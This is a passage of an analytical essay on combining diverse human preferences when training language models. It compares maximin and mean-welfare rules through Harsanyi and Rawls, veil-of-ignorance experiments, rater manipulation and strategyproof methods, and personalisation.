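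The method still requires more than a ranking of the responses. To rank policies that mix responses, the developer must know the relative sizes of the gaps between a group's utilities. For example, the minority prefers C for certain (a utility of 4) to an even chance of B or D (an average of 3.5). If its members always choose the response they value more, the developer cannot learn this preference from comparisons between single responses.

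The researchers tested the method in simulations of inspectors who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses and had a random multiplier for the cost of an incident there. The table gives the Gini index averaged over ten simulations. The index measures inequality, and 0 means that everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
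|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Maximin on raw rewards | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count over policies | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The method produced the most equal results, but the test was biased toward it. The researchers calculated inequality after rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which treats the random multipliers as meaningless. If a person with a large multiplier did suffer more from an incident, protecting that person, as maximin does, would have been right. The comparison also omitted maximin on the rescaled rewards, a simpler rule that also ignores the multipliers. It therefore shows that maximin on unscaled rewards is sensitive to scale, but not that ranking policies is better than rescaling.

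Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models. The simulations had 243 possible states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms. Counting policies would also be a problem because almost every possible policy for a language model would produce gibberish. Any coherent policy would therefore rank above nearly all the others for every group, and the shares would barely distinguish a well-served group from a neglected one. A developer could count only policies close to the reference policy, but the choice of how close could change which group appears worst off.

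## Should the worst-off group decide?

A developer who could measure every group's satisfaction on one scale would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the worst-off group. Maximizing mean welfare gives it none, while maximin gives it absolute priority, however much everyone else loses. The best-known arguments for these rules come from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, and neither argument fully applies to people rating chatbot responses. The arguments support giving badly served groups some extra weight, but not absolute priority.

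### Harsanyi's case for mean welfare

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum of utilities from three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their chances.
2. Society ranks lotteries in the same way, using a utility scale of its own.
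3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

The example from Zhong and colleagues shows why these premises lead to a sum. One group values responses K, L and M at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. A coin toss between K and M gives both groups an expected 0.5, the same as L, so by the third premise society must rank the toss and L equally. By the second premise, the toss is worth the average of K and M, so L must be worth that average too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum always meets this condition.

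Maximin has to violate one of the premises. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average scores, so it ranks the coin toss above both K and M, which violates the second premise. If a developer instead applied maximin to each response separately, the toss would be worth zero and L would be worth 0.5. This would violate the third premise, because nobody prefers one to the other.

Aouad and colleagues cite this theorem to justify aiming for the population's average utility. But the theorem's utilities describe how people choose between risks. For example, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) infers that someone who pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars values 1,000 dollars at least a thousand times as much as 5 dollars. Raters instead choose between two responses they can read, and the fitted scores reflect how consistently they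 choose, so adding up those scores does not give the theorem's sum of utilities.

The third premise can be false. Raters may be indifferent between a true answer and a confident false one because they cannot tell which is true, but a developer who knows should not be indifferent. The premise also leaves out people who did not rate anything, including anyone a response might harm.

The second premise is open to a moral objection. A developer might reasonably think that tossing a coin between K and M is fairer than always producing K, because the toss gives both groups a chance. But under expected utility, a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them.

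Even if all three premises hold, the theorem does not require the weights to be equal, or even positive. Harsanyi derives equal weights from his other argument, which says that people making a moral judgment should choose as if they had the same chance of being anyone in society. Someone who maximises expected utility will then choose whatever gives the highest average utility. In the student-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant makes most users 1 unit worse off but the others 10 units better off, which raises the average, so this person would want the chatbot to mention it.

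### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. In it, people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, wealth or talents. Rawls held that because they have no evidence for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, they should use maximin and choose the society whose worst position is best.

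Not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify maximin, however. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without them, and in the student-aid example maximin is the odd one out:

| Rule | Mention the grant | Leave it out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both positions as equally likely | average 4.5 | average 0 | Mention |
| Maximin | lowest −1 | lowest 0 | Leave out |
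| Minimax regret | largest regret 1 | largest regret 10 | Mention |
| Hurwicz's rule (here, half best case and half worst) | 4.5 | 0 | Mention |

Under Hurwicz's rule, the chooser decides how much weight to give the best case. The result matches maximin's here only if that weight is below one eleventh.

Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Someone might have to choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a candidate wins and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Their choice shows which result they treat as at least as likely. By the same reasoning, people who follow maximin act as if they were almost certain to end up worst off. The objection is stronger for developers because they can often estimate each group's share of users.

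Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is moral and not a technical question about decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. If so, knowing each group's size does not settle the matter. A developer could know that a group makes up 5 percent of users and still think its members are owed a justification of their own.

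A second argument for maximin is mathematical. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, under some mild conditions, a rule based on comparing people's levels of satisfaction but not their gains must be leximin. This is a reason to use leximin only when a developer cannot compare gains. Another route to leximin starts from a moral condition called Hammond equity, which says that helping a worse-off person at the expense of a better-off one is never a change for the worse, provided the first person does not overtake the second. Accepting this modest-sounding condition means accepting most of maximin, because it implies that lowering one person's utility from 9 to 2.2 in order to raise another's from 2 to 2.1 is not a change for the worse.

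The argument for maximin that best fits chatbots concerns groups that lose every time. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with two possible responses, and the same 60 percent of users prefer one response while the other 40 percent prefer the other. If everyone has the same amount at stake, maximizing mean welfare gives the majority its preferred response on all 100 prompts. The minority could accept losing often, but it has a reasonable complaint about never winning. Maximin, applied to the groups' averages, would give each group its preferred response on 50 prompts. But a developer could also answer the complaint by giving the minority 40 prompts, in proportion to its size. The complaint is a reason to give the minority something, but it doesn't show that the minority's interests should always come first.

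### What Rawls's principle covers

Rawls's difference principle applies maximin to inequalities of income, wealth, powers and prerogatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, not to the satisfaction of preferences. The "least advantaged" are the people with the least of these goods, and they may not be the raters who are least satisfied with a chatbot's answers. The principle also applies only after society has secured equal basic liberties, which come first, and fair equality of opportunity.

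The definition of "worst-off" can reverse the result. In the student-aid example, maximin over satisfaction with responses selects an answer that leaves out the grant. The least advantaged by Rawls's standard are the poorer students, and a rule that put their income and opportunities first would select an answer that mentions it.

Rawls's principles also apply to what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether private companies belong to it. Some philosophers include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others judge by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, a system that decided who got loans or university places might qualify. That is harder to argue for a system that only decides how long an answer to an everyday question should be.

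Developers can therefore borrow Rawls's method, but they need a separate argument for applying maximin to satisfaction scores.

### Objections to maximin and possible replies

**Under maximin, a tiny gain for the worst-off can outweigh any loss to others.** In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, although the first would gain far more.

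Rawls replied in 1974 that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the example applies equally to a national policy affecting hundreds of thousands of patients. Rawls's reply also gives little support for applying maximin to individual AI responses, since those are small-scale choices. MaxMin-RLHF averages over all prompts, which brings the rule closer to a general policy, but a small gain in the worst-off group's average can still justify a large loss in everyone else's.

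A better reply is to moderate the rule, either with a power mean between Nash welfare and maximin or with a floor. Harsanyi himself thought maximin and mean welfare would agree in most situations, and that maximin could be a useful approximation where utilities are hard to compare in detail, as in studies of taxation. But he thought mean welfare gave the better answer whenever the two clearly differed.

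**Group size doesn't affect maximin's result.** In the earlier example with responses A to D, maximin selects D because it is better for the 40 percent. It would still select D if that group made up only 1 percent of raters. Compared with B, 99 percent of raters would then lose 4 points each so that 1 percent could gain 3.

Because maximin ignores group size, it does not penalise a group for being scarce in the data. This is an advantage because a group's share of the raters often reflects whom a company recruited. But a developer can correct for skewed recruitment with fewer drawbacks by weighting groups according to their share of users.

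**The result depends on how the developer draws the groups.** Suppose the developer divides the same raters by region, and each region contains the same 60 to 40 mix. Both regions then value the four responses at 6.0, 6.2, 5.8 and 5.0 on average. Maximin chooses B, as mean welfare does, and no longer accounts for the minority's lower satisfaction. At the other extreme, if every rater is a separate group, one careless or very unusual person can determine the result.

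Clustering raters by their answers avoids arbitrary demographic lines, but the developer still has to choose the number of clusters. Maximin is at least unaffected when someone splits a group into two halves with identical preferences, whereas a rule that gave every group equal weight would double that group's influence.

**A group that wants harmful responses gains leverage.** Suppose 2 percent of raters want instructions for making a weapon and the other 98 percent mildly dislike such answers, perhaps because the harm would fall on strangers:

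| Response | Utility for the 2% | Utility for the 98% | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the instructions | 10 | −5 | **−5** |
| Refuses at length | −9 | 3 | −9 |
| Refuses briefly | −10 | 5 | −10 |

Maximin provides the instructions. Mean welfare would refuse briefly, although it too could go wrong if enough raters wanted the instructions.

One reply is to rule out harmful responses first and apply maximin only to the rest, much as Rawls puts basic liberties before the difference principle. This prevents the worst result, but the 2 percent are still the worst-off group, so maximin would select a long refusal, which gives them 1 point more than a brief one and everyone else 2 points less. Measuring regret against each group's best permitted response fixes this case. The 2 percent lose at most 1 point from a brief refusal, while the others lose 2 from a long one, so the regret rule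 selects the brief refusal.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi made different predictions about what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The four fields had different numbers of trees, so some positions were much better than others. An AI assistant would also help, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the richest fields, or to collect trees for the most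 disadvantaged players. In half the design, the only difference was whether participants learned their own position before or after choosing.

People were more likely to favor helping the disadvantaged when they chose behind the veil of ignorance. In the first study, their odds of choosing the principle that did so were 9.3 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, found smaller effects, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. In one of these, participants moved a figure around a virtual field instead of reading a description of the harvest.

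The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The most informative answers came from participants who would lose money by keeping their principle. Among these participants in the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to that choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only 29 percent of those behind the veil and 33 percent of those who had known their position did so.

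The design was closer to Harsanyi's version of the veil than to Rawls's, because chance decided who got which field. Someone interested only in their expected bonus should have maximised the harvest, but most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. Caution about risk does not seem to explain this. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 percent. The 51 percent figure probably overstates the role of fairness, since participants explained their choices after making them, and "fair" is a natural word for helping the disadvantaged.

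In one of two smaller studies, the effect persisted even when participants knew that the other players were programs, which is surprising if they were trying to be fair to people. In the other, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", although participants could still see charts of who would get what. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that moral language helps to trigger the reasoning. That study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect, with only 196 participants in the analysis.

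These results show that many people want an assistant to favour the disadvantaged, but not that they endorse maximin. Participants had only two options and could not choose a compromise. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for maximising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They also cite a 2019 finding by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman that reasoning behind a veil leads people to favour the greater good. Maximin is hardest to defend when it imposes a huge loss on others to give the worst-off a tiny gain, and no one in the tree-harvesting studies faced that choice. All the participants in the first study lived in the United Kingdom, and the later studies used the same recruitment criteria.

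### How raters could manipulate the result

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that raters answer honestly. Paid raters often have little reason to answer dishonestly, but people who care how a widely used model discusses abortion or immigration may have a strong one.

Pooled training rewards raters for sounding more certain than they are. Suppose half the raters slightly prefer A and choose it 60 percent of the time, while the other half prefer B more strongly and choose it 70 percent of the time. A gets 45 percent of the votes and B wins. If the first half exaggerate as much as possible by always choosing A, A's share rises to 65 percent and A wins.

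Raters who already choose firmly may have nothing to gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for pooled training when utilities are linear, users face the same pairs of responses that raters judged, and the model picks between the two in proportion to its predictions. Each vote then shifts the model slightly towards the response the rater chose, so an honest vote always helps the rater.

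The incentive changes when a weak penalty makes the policy almost always produce the top-scoring response. In the four-response example, honest answers lead to A, which is worth nothing to the minority. If the minority pretended to prefer B to C and D, B's Borda count would rise from 0.53 to 0.80, above A's 0.60. The policy would then produce B, which is worth 2 to the minority. In this case the lie would also raise mean welfare, from 6.0 to 6.2, but a lie that helps one group will often hurt the rest.

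Under maximin, a rater gains by appearing to suffer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how this could work against MaxMin-RLHF, with two raters and two responses:

| Response | Rater 1's true score | Rater 1's claimed score | Rater 2's score | Lowest score if rater 1 is honest | Lowest score if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
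| First | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | **0.375** |

Rater 1 finds the first response acceptable but claims it is worthless. Maximin then switches to the second, which rater 1 prefers. To tell this lie, rater 1 only has to choose the second response 68 percent of the time on this pair instead of 56. The example assumes the policy must choose one response. If it could mix the two, it would produce the second 57 percent of the time, so rater 1 would still gain by lying.

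Maximin also gives members of small groups unusual power. In a group of 30, each rater supplies a thirtieth of the group's data, and if the group appears to be worst off, its reward model guides the training of the whole policy. If all the groups' data were pooled, the same rater might be one among thousands.

Methods that add up separately estimated utilities are also vulnerable to dishonest raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one liar ruins the result of Zhong and colleagues' method when it maximises mean welfare. For example, 100 honest raters might each value one response at 1, while a last rater would gain only 0.01 from another response that is worthless to everyone else. If the last rater claims to value that response at slightly more than 100, it gets chosen. This works only if the liar can claim a preference a hundred times stronger than anyone else's.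 Putting everyone's scores on the same range would prevent this lie, but would also ignore real differences in what people have at stake.

### What protection against lying costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible mean welfare, however much data it has.

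The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. When a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, it is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their favourite. A strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over such dictatorships and rules that consider only two fixed options. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1, all share a second choice worth 0.99, and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice has a mean of 0.99, while a random rater's favourite has a mean of about 0.1. With enough options, a rule that considers only two fixed ones is unlikely to include the shared choice.

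The result is less discouraging when the system chooses between only two responses, because a majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact* builds strategyproof rules from separate votes of this kind. One of these rules, random dictatorship, can in theory do arbitrarily badly when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. That pattern did not arise in the paper's four datasets of real choices, so random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare.

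Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, along with the uncertainty in the estimate. For each feature, it takes the median across raters instead of the average. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

The median protects against exaggeration. Suppose five raters give length weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The median is 0.5 and the average is 0.3. If the last rater claims a weight of 300, the average jumps to 59.7 but the median stays at 0.5. That rater could move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which would move it further from the 3 they actually want.

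With d features and n comparisons from each of k raters, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). The limit also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. The limit on how far the policy falls short of the best mean welfare is roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each rater, which is eight times as many in total.

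The method makes the restrictive assumptions that utilities are linear in known features and that the policy can change each feature without affecting the others. The second is hard to satisfy for a chatbot, which can't easily add detail without adding length.

The welfare guarantee also requires the median to be close to the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues support this with a lemma for all distributions without heavy tails, but the lemma is false for lopsided ones. In the student-aid example, the weights on mentioning the grant are −1 for 80 percent of users and 10 for the rest. The median is −1 and the mean is 1.2, however many raters take part, so the method would leave the grant out. Using the median protects against people who exaggerate what they have at stake, but here it would also ignore how much the grant matters to the other 20 percent.

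### Personalising responses instead of combining preferences

The conflict between maximin and mean welfare disappears if each user can have a different response. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Cristina Gârbacea argues that developers should personalize responses wherever they safely can. Users with unusual tastes would then get better answers without making anyone else's worse.

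This argument is convincing for disagreements over length and format, which Zhang and colleagues found to underlie many contested pairs. Someone who wants a short answer about necklaces is not harmed when another user gets a long one, so there is no reason to look for a length both can tolerate.

Gârbacea replies to several objections:

- **Cost.** A developer does not need to train a separate model for every user. Small add-on sets of parameters can adapt a shared model, and one system can serve thousands of them on a single graphics processor.
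- **Unstable preferences.** People's wishes change with mood and task, but tastes in style and level of expertise are fairly steady, and a model can treat the two differently.
- **Manipulation.** A model that knows a user's values and weaknesses could exploit them. Gârbacea accepts the danger but considers it manageable if users can inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.
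- **Filter bubbles.** A system could keep confirming what a user already believes. Gârbacea would require some diversity of viewpoint, and points out that shared models carry the opposite risk. In one study she cites, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

The evidence for the benefits is weaker than the argument makes it seem. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform others by 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks based on individual users' histories, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether people are better off. The claim that nobody loses also leaves out users' loss of privacy. In the student-aid example, the chatbot would need to know or guess a student's family income.

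Gârbacea would let users personalise style, tone and level of detail freely, require safeguards for personalisation on sensitive or value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

### When everyone has to share one answer

Some disagreements remain however well a model is tailored to its users. *Algorithmic Impact* starts from the point that a decision affecting several people is a social choice. When families disagree about which of two patients should get a kidney, the hospital can still give it to only one. All readers of a public post see the same note on it. If a response could help a user hurt someone else, the potential victim has an interest in it whatever the user wants. A chatbot also needs a default for new users it has no information about.

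People still have to decide together where personalisation should stop. Raters disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, so even if limits on harmful content "must remain universal", someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Gârbacea recommends transparent deliberation and a way to contest the outcome, but doesn't propose a particular rule for settling disagreements.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. These decisions depend on one another. For instance, a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must recruit enough of its members, record who gave each answer, and collect some evidence of how much those members have at stake.

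Social choice theory can show what a rule will do and which combinations of goals are impossible, but it doesn't establish whether Harsanyi's ideal or Rawls's is better, or who should choose between them. Developers who avoid the question still make a choice in practice, because under pooled training, whom they recruit as raters determines how much each person's preferences count.
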